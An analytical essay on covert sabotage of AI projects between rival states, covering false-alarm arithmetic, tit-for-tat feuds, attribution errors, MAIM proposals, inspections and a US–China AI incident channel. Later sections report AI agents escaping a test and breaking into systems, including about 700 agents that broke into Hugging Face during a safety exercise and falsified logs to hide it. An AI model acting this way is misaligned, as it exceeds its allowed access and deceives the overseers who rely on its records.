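A developer that feared sabotage might install a system to flag suspicious failures. Suppose a training run has 400 ordinary faults, close to Meta's count, and 4 acts of sabotage, and the system flags 90% of the sabotage and wrongly flags 5% of the faults. On average, it would raise 3.6 real alarms and 20 false ones, so only about 15% of its alarms would be real.

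| Sabotage flagged | Ordinary faults flagged | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 3.6 | 20 | 15% |
| 100% | 5% | 4 | 20 | 17% |
| 90% | 1% | 3.6 | 4 | 47% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 3.6 | 0.4 | 90% |

Catching every act of sabotage barely helps because faults far outnumber attacks, and cutting false alarms helps much more. The total number of alarms is not very informative either. With no sabotage, the system would raise about 20 alarms, but chance could easily make that 16 or 24, so three or four extra would not stand out.

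An alarm that is 15% likely to be real is worth investigating, and investigators may find malicious code or a defector who can explain it. Before retaliating, a government should also weigh the good that answering a real attack would do against the harm of answering an innocent fault. If the two are equal, it should retaliate only when it is more than 50% sure the attack is real. If the good is six times the harm, the threshold falls to about 14%, and the government should retaliate after every 15% alarm even though 85% of them are false. Letting a real attack pass does more harm as a rival's project nears completion, so a government with the same monitoring system could retaliate late in a race after an alarm that it would only have investigated earlier.

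### Tit for tat with errors

The last section considered countries that answer one attack with sabotage in every later round. A milder strategy is tit for tat, in which a country starts with restraint and then copies its rival's last move. Without errors, two countries that play tit for tat never attack each other.

One error is enough to start a feud. If country A mistakes a fault for sabotage, it attacks in the next round. Country B retaliates, A retaliates in turn, and the two alternate attacks indefinitely, each convinced that it is only responding. An abstract of *Uncertainty and the Evolution of Cooperation* calls such feuds vendettas and says it is well known that errors can start them between strategies that never attack first.

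Let *e* be the chance that a move goes wrong, so that restraint comes across as sabotage or sabotage as restraint. Let *f* be the chance that a country forgives an apparent attack, and *x* the share of rounds in which each country appears to hold back. A country intends restraint if its rival appeared to hold back, or if the rival appeared to attack and the country forgives it. The chance of that is *x* + (1 − *x*)*f*. Errors then reverse a proportion *e* of moves in each direction. In the long run the result must equal *x* again, which gives

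*x* = (*e* + (1 − 2*e*)*f*) / (1 − (1 − 2*e*)(1 − *f*))

| Apparent attacks forgiven | Restraint if 1% of moves go wrong | Restraint if 5% of moves go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 92% | 74% |
| One third | 97% | 88% |

Under tit for tat without forgiveness, even rare errors eventually reduce restraint to 50%. Rarer errors only slow the decline. With one round a month, restraint takes almost 3 years (about 34 rounds) to fall from 100% to 75% if 1% of moves go wrong, and about 29 years (350 rounds) if 0.1% do. A short AI race might therefore end before most of this decline happens, though a feud could start in the first month.

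A little forgiveness can greatly shorten a feud, because the feud can end the first time either country lets an apparent attack pass. If countries forgive 10% of attacks, a feud lasts about ten rounds. If they forgive a third, it lasts about three. *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma* (Grim, 1996) credits Nowak and Sigmund with showing in 1992 that plain tit for tat does not win in the long run when players make errors.

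Another remedy is contrition, which means that a country that has attacked by mistake accepts the retaliation without responding. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that generosity works very well against players who have not adapted to noise, while contrition restores cooperation even faster among players who have. But contrition requires a country to know that it made a mistake. It could help after an intelligence officer exceeded his orders, but not when a country is wrongly blamed for a hardware fault, because that country never attacked.

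### How a deniable attacker exploits forgiveness

In the previous section's arsenal example, a country gains 1 in a round when it sabotages a rival without retaliation and loses 1 when both attack. If both hold back, each gets 0. A country that attacks every round therefore comes out ahead only if its rival retaliates less than half the time, so a rival that detects every attack can forgive up to half of them without making constant sabotage profitable.

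If the attacker can pass off some attacks as faults, the rival can forgive far fewer of the attacks it recognises. When it fails to recognise 40% of attacks, it can forgive at most about 17% of the rest. When it misses half, it can forgive none. Deniability and forgiveness both lower the chance of retaliation, so a victim that wants to be patient first needs to be good at recognising attacks. *Uncertainty and the Evolution of Cooperation* similarly reports in its abstract a sharp trade-off between being cooperative and being hard to exploit.

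Errors about AI sabotage are also unlikely to be symmetrical, since developers usually assume that a failed training run is a technical problem. Let *a* be the chance that restraint looks like an attack and *b* the chance that an attack looks like restraint. Under plain tit for tat, the share of moves that are restrained settles at *b*/(*a* + *b*). If *a* is 1% and *b* is 30%, that is about 97%, nearly the same as forgiving a third of attacks achieved. Missed attacks calm a feud because nobody retaliates for them. Signorino (1996), in *Simulating International Cooperation under Uncertainty*, finds that this favourable kind of noise can help forgiving strategies end a run of retaliation, but also opens them to exploitation.

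Better detection can therefore reduce restraint. If the developer's new security tools cut *b* from 30% to 1% and leave *a* unchanged, restraint falls from 97% to 50%. This calculation assumes that neither country takes advantage of the other's failure to detect attacks. A country facing a determined saboteur would still want the tools, but it should expect to find more reasons to retaliate, and some of the attacks it detects may be retaliation for its own.

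### Blaming the wrong country

Tit for tat has only two players, so the victim always knows whom to blame. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) studies a defender that faces several possible attackers, one of which may get an opportunity to attack. The defender then sees evidence that suggests whether an attack took place and who was responsible, and wants to punish the guilty country but not an innocent one.

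The defender can make three kinds of mistake. It can perceive an attack that didn't happen, as the Democratic National Committee did in 2018, when it reported a Russian intrusion that was actually a test by hackers working for the party in Michigan. It can miss an attack, as Iran did with Stuxnet. It can also blame the wrong party, as the United States did in 1998. While the country was preparing for possible military action in Iraq, its Defense Department discovered intrusions that came through Abu Dhabi. Investigators first blamed Iraq, and the government sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

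In this model, one country's aggression makes the others more aggressive. Suppose a clue turns up twice as often when country B has attacked as when country A has. If A and B attack equally often, there is a 67% chance that B was responsible when the clue appears. If A triples its attacks, that chance falls to 40%, because A now carries out a larger share of the attacks. A defender that retaliates only when it is at least 60% sure will no longer retaliate against B when it sees this clue, so B can attack more safely. B's extra attacks then make it more suspect again, which is partly why attacks in the model settle at a single level and do not keep rising.

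Baliga and colleagues conclude that a government cannot deter its rivals one at a time. If American officials concentrate on China and Russia, other countries can attack more freely, and those attacks make China and Russia less suspect. Countries may also frame each other. American authorities say that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics, relying on North Korea's reputation for hacking. An AI race gives countries another reason to do this. In the last section's example, a third country finished first because the two leading countries sabotaged each other, so it would gain from provoking that sabotage.

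Better evidence does not always improve deterrence. Baliga and colleagues show this using an example with invented numbers, in which Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first, Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks and correctly identifies the rest. It misses a third of Saudi attacks, mistakes a third for Israeli ones and correctly identifies a third. Israel takes 80% of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia takes 50%. An attack that looks Israeli therefore has a 76% chance of being Israeli, just enough for Iran to retaliate, and one that looks Saudi is certainly Saudi.

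Iran now learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they appear to come from Saudi Arabia. If nobody else changed their behaviour, there would be only a 38% chance that an attack that looked Saudi was Saudi, so Iran stops retaliating for those attacks. Saudi Arabia then attacks at every opportunity. This lowers the chance that an Israeli-looking attack is Israeli to 62%, and Iran stops retaliating altogether. Israel and Saudi Arabia now both attack whenever they can, and attacks occur in 67% of periods, up from 43%. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it bought tools that proved more of its failures were deliberate but gave misleading evidence about who had caused them.

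Looking for conclusive evidence of who launched an attack can also encourage attacks. If American investigators discover a snippet of code that only North Korean hackers use, they may doubt that an attack without it came from North Korea, and so not retaliate when they previously would have. In a simple version of the model with one attacker, such a discovery raises the share of opportunities that the attacker takes from 25% to 33%.

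Reducing false alarms always helps, and so does detecting more attacks that the defender can trace to the right attacker. If detecting more attacks doesn't change how accurately the defender identifies attackers, only the ratio of the detection rate to the false-alarm rate matters. In the training-run example, this ratio starts at 18. Perfect detection would raise it to 20, while cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% would raise it to 90.

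Baliga and colleagues also find that gaining a more destructive way to retaliate always benefits the defender, but gaining a milder one can undermine deterrence. Covert sabotage is a mild option on the escalation ladder. A government that can respond to sabotage in kind may do so instead of imposing sanctions or worse, and a saboteur that expects the milder response has less to fear.

Their model ends after one act of retaliation, so it cannot produce a spiral by itself. But wrongful retaliation is the error that starts a feud under tit for tat. A country punished for something it didn't do knows it was innocent, and may conclude that its accuser was only looking for an excuse.

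### Mistakes about a rival's progress

A government can also misjudge how far its rival has got. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary for AI Frontiers, Arnold argues that MAIM requires the United States and China to observe each other's AI development much better than they can. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it was racing towards superintelligence, and sabotage what was really a national cloud computing project. Or it might watch the chips closely and miss a new algorithm that needed far fewer of them. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American policymakers with a model developed for considerably less than American companies were spending.

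Arnold adds that progress may come too quickly for spies to report it, that many laboratories spread across different sites are hard to watch, and that monitoring a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from stealing its secrets. Governments may also spread false information to make their projects seem less advanced. He fears a preemptive spiral, in which each country expects its rival to attack once the country seems close to superintelligence, believes that the attack would decide the race, and concludes that it must attack first.

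That reasoning assumes that one attack would decide the race. Covert tampering probably would not, and a country that expects to lose three weeks of progress has little reason to start a war to prevent it. The preemptive spiral is a greater danger if both countries expect attacks that would wreck whole data centres. Minor sabotage can still bring them closer to that point, because the developer may respond by tightening security, and a saboteur that loses its access may take the new secrecy as a sign that a breakthrough is near.

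Sarah Kreps, whose experiment on cyberattacks appeared earlier, argues in Perry World House and RAND's collection that this kind of ambiguity is more dangerous than AGI itself. Before AGI arrives, countries are unsure of their rivals' capabilities, intentions and red lines. Missiles can be counted, but much AI progress is hidden in private code and data. She concludes that faster development could make the world safer if key governments can follow it through signs such as published test results and how much computing power is in use. AGI might then help governments forecast how a rival would interpret their actions.

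The argument about speed is right only if the yearly danger stays roughly the same. If the yearly chance that a false alarm leads to serious retaliation is 5%, the total chance is about 64% over twenty years but only 14% over three. If compressing the race into three years raises the yearly chance to 30%, the total is 66%, slightly higher than for the slower race. A faster race would probably raise the yearly chance, because investigators would have less time to examine each failure and governments would have more to lose by waiting. In the same collection, Miles Brundage warns that fierce competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument depends mostly on transparency, which would help at any speed. But governments that expect sabotage have a strong reason to withhold the information she wants them to share.

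### Break-ins by companies' own AI agents

Kreps also worries that companies, which now lead AI development, could cause an escalation that no government intended. Suppose a company tests how well its AI agents can hack, and some escape the test and break into a government ministry's computers in another country. The ministry would see only a skilled intrusion from computers in a rival's territory, which would look much like the work of the rival's intelligence service.

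It is reasonable to infer that a government would mistake such an accident for a rival's attack. The rival's government might honestly deny responsibility and still be wrong about where the attack came from, because even the developer might not know at first. Until the developer found out, neither the developer nor its government could show contrition. The United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi over the 1998 intrusions by teenagers, and a break-in by escaped AI agents during a crisis over Taiwan could plausibly provoke a stronger response.

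Escaped agents would also make it easier for states to hide their sabotage. In Baliga and colleagues' model, they act like another aggressive attacker, making every other suspect look less guilty. A government that had sabotaged a rival's training run could blame a company's faulty test, and each real accident of this kind would make the excuse more believable. But AI agents may leave unusually good evidence. A developer may have records of its agents' reasoning and messages, which investigators seldom get from human hackers. However, a foreign government might not trust an account based on the developer's own records.

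### Does fear of the top rung stop a spiral?

Fear of nuclear war gives governments a reason to let ambiguous attacks pass, which has the same calming effect as forgiveness in the noisy game. Fear can also limit how harshly they respond. If an attack delays a country's work by three weeks and each reply is 20% harsher than the last, the tenth reply causes a delay of about 19 weeks. If each government is instead only 70% sure who was responsible and scales down its reply to match, each reply is 16% milder than the last, and the tenth causes a delay of about half a week.

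The spiral in this example dies out because governments are uncertain, but later evidence may remove that uncertainty. Stuxnet had been damaging centrifuges for more than a year when outside researchers exposed it. Suppose the developer with 24 alarms doesn't respond to any of them, and investigators later prove that four were attacks by the same rival, each of which set work back three weeks. The government then has to decide how to respond to all twelve weeks of lost work at once, with proof it can show its allies and public. The response that seems proportionate is now four times as large as it was after the first attack, and much harder to hide.

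This suggests that fear of the most severe escalation may delay retaliation more reliably than it prevents it. The historical evidence is mixed. India held back after Mumbai but not after later attacks, and the covert campaign against Iran ended in open war, though much else had changed in both cases. Western governments have publicly blamed Russia for sabotage without using force, so being confident about who was responsible does not always lead to violent retaliation.

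*The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, by Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, advises the United States to retaliate firmly when it has good information and to accept that it cannot deter or answer every cyberattack. It warns that retaliating every time risks punishing the wrong party and escalating into a catastrophic conflict. This is sound advice for an open-ended rivalry, because a government that waits for proof can still act on it next year. But a government that believed its rival was weeks away from an intelligence recursion might feel unable to wait, and would then be acting on an alarm that was probably false.

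## Measures to limit sabotage, and their side effects

A government is less likely to retaliate for a false alarm if it can question its rival, inspect the rival's project, or absorb the damage while it investigates. Strategists have proposed all of these. In the rule for covert sabotage, an attack pays if

*sdv* > *a* + *r*(*k* + *qL*)

As before, *s* is the chance of success, *d* the delay in weeks, *v* the value of each week, *a* the attacker's own cost, *r* the chance of a response, *k* its cost, *q* the chance that the response leads to the top rung, and *L* the loss there. Some proposals change these terms, and others reduce the errors that start a spiral.

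| Measure | What it changes | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer escalation ladder | Corrects estimates of *q* | Small attacks look safer |
| Remote data centres | Lowers *k* and *q* by reducing deaths | Missile strikes become easier to consider |
| Inspections | Fewer errors about a rival's progress | Inspectors gain access that spies would want |
| Pledges not to attack | Less fear of attack, higher *k* for visible attacks | Covert attacks may continue |
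| Resilience | Lowers *s* and *d* | Missile strikes may be the only attacks that still work |
| Forgiving small attacks | Lowers *r* | More small attacks |
| Incident channel | Fewer accidents mistaken for attacks | Silence looks like guilt |

### A clearer escalation ladder

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want AI powers to clarify the escalation ladder so that none of them mistakes a minor attack for the start of a war. Their example has thresholds for covert sabotage, overt sabotage and kinetic attacks. Rivals might not accept it as drawn, because it puts stealing a model's weights in the same band as tampering with a training run. A developer may lose far more from the theft of its best model than from tampering that sets it back three weeks.

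Suppose that, without an agreed escalation ladder, a saboteur puts *q* for tampering at 0.2% because it cannot guess how its rival would react. In the earlier example, its expected loss is then 2.8 against a gain of 1.8, so it holds back. If both countries agree that tampering is a low rung, its estimate of *q* might fall to 0.01%. Its expected loss would then be 0.9, so it would attack. The agreement makes tampering safer by making escalation less likely, which is the stability–instability paradox again.

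The same agreement could prevent a much worse mistake. A government that wrongly estimated *q* for destroying a data centre at 0.01% would expect to lose about 21 and gain 24, so it would attack. If talks convinced it that the true figure was 1%, its expected loss would rise to 110 and it would not attack. On these figures, it is worth accepting thirteen rounds of tampering to prevent one strike, because the tampering carries about a 0.013% chance of reaching the top rung and the strike about 0.9%. But governments may not keep to the rungs they agreed on. India went from a ground raid to missile strikes on air bases in nine years.

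Another of MAIM's recommendations would make attacks harder to interpret. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge, so that nobody can misread an attack. But they also want states to develop more ways to disrupt AI projects by cyberattack, including some that would leave few signs, because this would avoid missile strikes and cause little diplomatic trouble. A victim that sees only a failed training run receives no message, and if the attacker privately admitted what it did, it would lose the deniability that kept the chance of a response low. If that chance rose from 10% to 90%, the attacker's expected loss would rise from 0.9 to 5.7, far more than the delay is worth.

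### Remote sites and inspections

Nuclear powers put missile silos far from cities, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend the same for large data centres. An attack would then kill fewer people, and the victim might find it easier to show restraint. Suppose that remote siting cuts the attacker's loss from the victim's response from 20 to 10, and the chance of reaching the top rung from 1% to 0.1%. The attacker's expected loss falls from 110 to 20, which is less than its gain of 24. Each strike would do less harm, but a government would be more willing to order one. Advocates of MAIM might accept this, because rivals are more likely to believe a threat that a government could bear to carry out.

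The country a data centre is in may matter more than its distance from a city. In November 2026 President Trump said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). A strike on American soil would carry a greater risk of nuclear war than one in the Persian Gulf, so this policy would raise *q* for an attacker. It would also leave companies with fewer places to move work after an attack.

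Inspections would reduce errors because they could show whether a site is attempting an intelligence recursion or only running consumer services, which rivals have less reason to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues compare them to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let unarmed aircraft fly over their territory to show that they were not hiding missile deployments. The United States left that treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021, as relations between them worsened, so this kind of openness may not last until it is most useful.

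Because human inspectors might carry away secrets, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest AI verifiers, which would examine code and commands on site and report only whether the facility was creating a destabilising model. They call the idea speculative. The developer would have to trust the verifier not to leak or tamper, and the rival would have to trust that the developer had not deceived it. Even a verifier that wrongly flagged only 1% of innocent sites would produce about four false accusations a year if it checked 100 such sites every quarter. A correct finding could also be dangerous, since proof that a recursion has begun might convince a rival that this is its last chance to attack.

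States may also refuse inspections. In MIRI's essay on MAIM, Abecassis considers whether a country could force a rival to accept them by threatening assets unrelated to AI. He notes that such a threat seems unprecedented and that states would have reason to resist it as blackmail. He sees promise in adding inducements to the threats, such as credible assurances that other countries will share in AI's benefits. Such assurances would lower *v*.

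### Pledges not to attack

Mazarr, who thinks MAIM's threats would create a hair-trigger balance, proposes an alternative called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally commit not to preempt each other's AI progress, and would coordinate against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI projects, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and make its society and AI industry harder to disrupt. Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for the commitments to be enough, and sees them as a base for further measures.

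Whether a pledge not to race can help depends on the two countries' payoffs. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0. With these payoffs, a promise to refrain is worthless because each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. The paper's reply is that racing also raises catastrophic risks for the country that races.

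Suppose those risks reduce a racing country's payoff by 1.5 units. Racing alone is now worth 2.5, less than the 3 from mutual restraint, but racing is still better if the rival races (0.5 instead of 0). Each country should therefore refrain from racing if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. A pledge that raised this estimate from 40% to 60% would change its decision. A pledge not to sabotage could have a similar effect, because a country that does not expect an attack has less reason to rush.

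Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that preventive war is particularly plausible if a country cannot credibly commit in advance not to use AGI to dominate its adversaries. A promise to leave a rival's project alone does not address the rival's fear of being dominated. Mazarr suggests that the United States could show restraint in how it uses new AI capabilities. But restraint now would not show how it would act after winning the race to AGI, which is what its rivals worry about.

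Covert attacks are the hardest for a pledge to stop. A government that bombed a data centre after promising not to would anger its allies and give the victim good grounds to retaliate, whereas one that tampered with a training run could deny it. In September 2015 the United States and China agreed not to use hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain, which may have reduced theft for a while but did not end it. The security company FireEye found the next year that intrusions by groups based in China had fallen sharply, but that the fall had begun in 2014. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

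### Resilience and the danger of leaving only missile strikes

The main proposals disagree most clearly about hardening. Hendrycks and colleagues want formal understandings that states will not fortify their data centres, modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse, defend and duplicate its AI infrastructure, so that no one can cripple it with a first strike. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper by Frelinger and Mueller from April 2026, also relies on resilience.

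AGI Rideout is a strategy for avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, rather than for winning or slowing the race. Frelinger and Mueller recommend making the AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI-enabled weapons. The first measure lowers *s* and *d* for anyone who attacks the United States. The second could lower *v* for the United States, because a country that expects to survive its rival's new weapons has less reason to sabotage the project that might produce them. Neither measure depends on a promise from China, as a mutual pledge would.

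Resilience can make petty sabotage no longer worthwhile. If better backups cut the delay from tampering from three weeks to one, the expected gain falls from 1.8 to 0.6, below the cost of 0.9. But a frightened government may then look for an attack that still works. Suppose it thinks a recursion is close and values each week of delay at 4.8 units instead of 1. It prefers tampering, with a net gain of about 7.7, to destroying the data centre with a missile, with a net gain of about 5.2. If tighter security cuts the chance that tampering works from 60% to 10%, the net gain from tampering falls to about 0.5, and the missile strike becomes the better choice.

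Dispersing the project would reduce the delay a strike could cause. If that delay fell from 40 weeks to 10, the attacker's expected gain would be about 29, less than the 110 it would lose by striking. But a developer can tighten its computer security much faster than it can move or bury its buildings. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre takes three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and would push a project's total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. For several years, a developer might therefore be well protected against hackers but exposed to missiles, and a rival could see that its chance to strike was ending. A government that wants to avoid this should spread its computing across several sites while it improves its security, even if the security work could go faster.

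Resilience can also make a country more willing to attack others. If the country would lose 1 unit instead of 5 from retaliation in kind, its expected loss from tampering with a rival's project falls from 0.9 to 0.5. The danger is greatest if only one country is well protected. If both are, each has less to fear from retaliation but also less to gain by attacking.

A resilient country can more easily forgive small attacks, which helps to end feuds that began by mistake. But if its rival notices and halves its estimate of the chance of a response, the rival's expected loss from tampering falls from 0.9 to 0.6. The previous section's arithmetic also showed that a victim that misses half of all attacks cannot safely forgive any that it detects. Waiting for evidence before responding is safer than forgiving, provided the saboteur expects an eventual response.

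### The India–Pakistan agreement on nuclear installations

India and Pakistan have agreed not to destroy or damage each other's nuclear installations, or to help anyone else do so. In the mid-1980s Pakistan feared that India would bomb its uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta, as Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Rajiv Gandhi and Benazir Bhutto signed the agreement on 31 December 1988, and it took effect in 1991. Every 1 January since 1992, the two governments have exchanged lists of the installations and their locations. They did so in 2026, less than eight months after firing missiles at each other's air bases.

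There is no credible report that either country has attacked a nuclear plant in any of their crises since then. The agreement may deserve some of the credit, particularly for calming fears of a surprise raid like Israel's. But it required little of either country, since radiation from a wrecked reactor could have drifted over the attacker's own people, and neither needed to hit one to achieve its aims in Kashmir. The agreement did not stop Kargil or the militants' attacks, or keep Indian missiles away from an air base near the headquarters of Pakistan's nuclear command.

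The agreement also doesn't provide for inspections, and the lists are secret. Each government reportedly left an enrichment plant off its first list. After the fighting in 2025, rumours spread that India had struck a suspected nuclear site in the Kirana Hills. India's air force denied it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said it knew of no radiation leak from any Pakistani nuclear facility. Because the lists are secret, they could not settle the question in public.

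### What the military hotlines did

The heads of military operations in the Indian and Pakistani armies have had a direct telephone line since the 1970s. In February 2021 they agreed to observe a ceasefire along the Line of Control, where India had counted more than 5,000 violations the year before. The firing almost stopped and stayed rare until April 2025. On 10 May 2025 they used the line to arrange an end to that month's fighting, although American officials had also been pressing both governments to stop. The hotline helped most when both sides already wanted to stop fighting and needed a quick way to arrange it.

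A harder test came in March 2022, when India mistakenly fired a missile that crashed in Pakistan. It killed nobody, and Pakistan's military said it was unarmed. India did not promptly warn Pakistan over the hotline, and it admitted the mistake only two days later, after Pakistan had announced the intrusion. Pakistan did not retaliate, but the two countries were not in a crisis at the time, and the outcome might have been different during the crisis of May 2025. A government whose own equipment has caused the problem may spend the first hours, when its rival most needs to hear from it, finding out what happened and deciding how much to admit.

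False messages are also a danger. After the 2008 Mumbai attack, a caller pretending to be India's foreign minister reportedly threatened Pakistan's president with war, and Pakistan put its air force on alert. Officers who speak to each other regularly on a known line should be harder to impersonate.

### What a pact for data centres would need

Reactors are easier to define than AI data centres because they contain radioactive material, whereas a data centre that trains a dangerous model may look the same from outside as one that stores photographs. A pact would therefore need a measurable threshold, such as electricity use or the number of advanced chips, and regular revisions as developers learned to train capable models with less of either. Governments would also have to get accurate lists from private companies and decide whether to include sites in third countries. The largest sites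 are visible from space, so listing them would reveal little, but a list of smaller ones could help an attacker.

The pact would also have to define damage. The India–Pakistan text covers the destruction of installations or damage to them. A saboteur could corrupt a model without damaging any machines, so a pact with similar wording could forbid missile strikes but permit the most likely attacks. Clearly banning tampering would improve the wording, but victims would still struggle to prove a violation.

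The larger problem is that a rival may want to destroy a data centre because of the work going on inside, whereas it gains little by wrecking a power reactor. An unconditional ban on attacks would remove the threat on which MAIM depends. A compromise would protect only the sites that governments list and open to inspection, and withdraw protection from any site used to attempt a recursion. Governments would then have a reason to declare their data centres, since an undeclared one would be a legitimate target. But an inspector's false alarm could expose a compliant site to attack, so the pact would need a way to appeal against a finding before anyone acted on it.

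### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have started with communication. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that American officials announced plans for an AI incident line before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026. On 25 September the White House announced the channel and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that China confirmed both the next day but used the term "AI".

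Incidents involving companies' own AI agents had already shown why such a channel might be useful. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform, during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Such falsification makes it less likely that agents' own records would clear a government of blame. In June 2026, an OpenAI model also entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

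Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that intrusions by autonomous agents would be a likely reason to use the channel. Both governments would first have to require companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on, and probably assign technical staff. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. With that threshold, they might never discuss a spoiled training run.

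By mid-November the governments had published few of these details. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue should help prevent misunderstandings and that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert.

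After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump announced that they would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ reported no details of these or of when negotiations would take place. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in any major military decision involving AI. That understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. It concerns how the two countries use AI in war and does not forbid sabotage of AI projects.

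The channel's value will depend on whether an innocent government can say something that a guilty one could not. Suppose an alarm is 15% likely to be a real attack, as in the earlier example, and the victim asks its rival for an explanation. If every government denies responsibility, whether guilty or not, a denial leaves that probability at 15%. If an innocent government can always supply convincing technical evidence and a guilty one can fake it only 10% of the time, receiving the evidence lowers the probability to about 2%. Such evidence might include a company's internal records, which neither the company nor its government would be eager to share. Triolo thought the channel's durability would depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

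An innocent government may also be slow. If it can meet the victim's deadline for evidence only 60% of the time, a missed deadline raises the victim's estimate of the probability that it was really attacked from 15% to about 28%, leaving it more suspicious than if it had never asked. India took two days to explain a missile it had fired itself, and a government that first has to learn from a private company what the company's agents have done could easily take longer.
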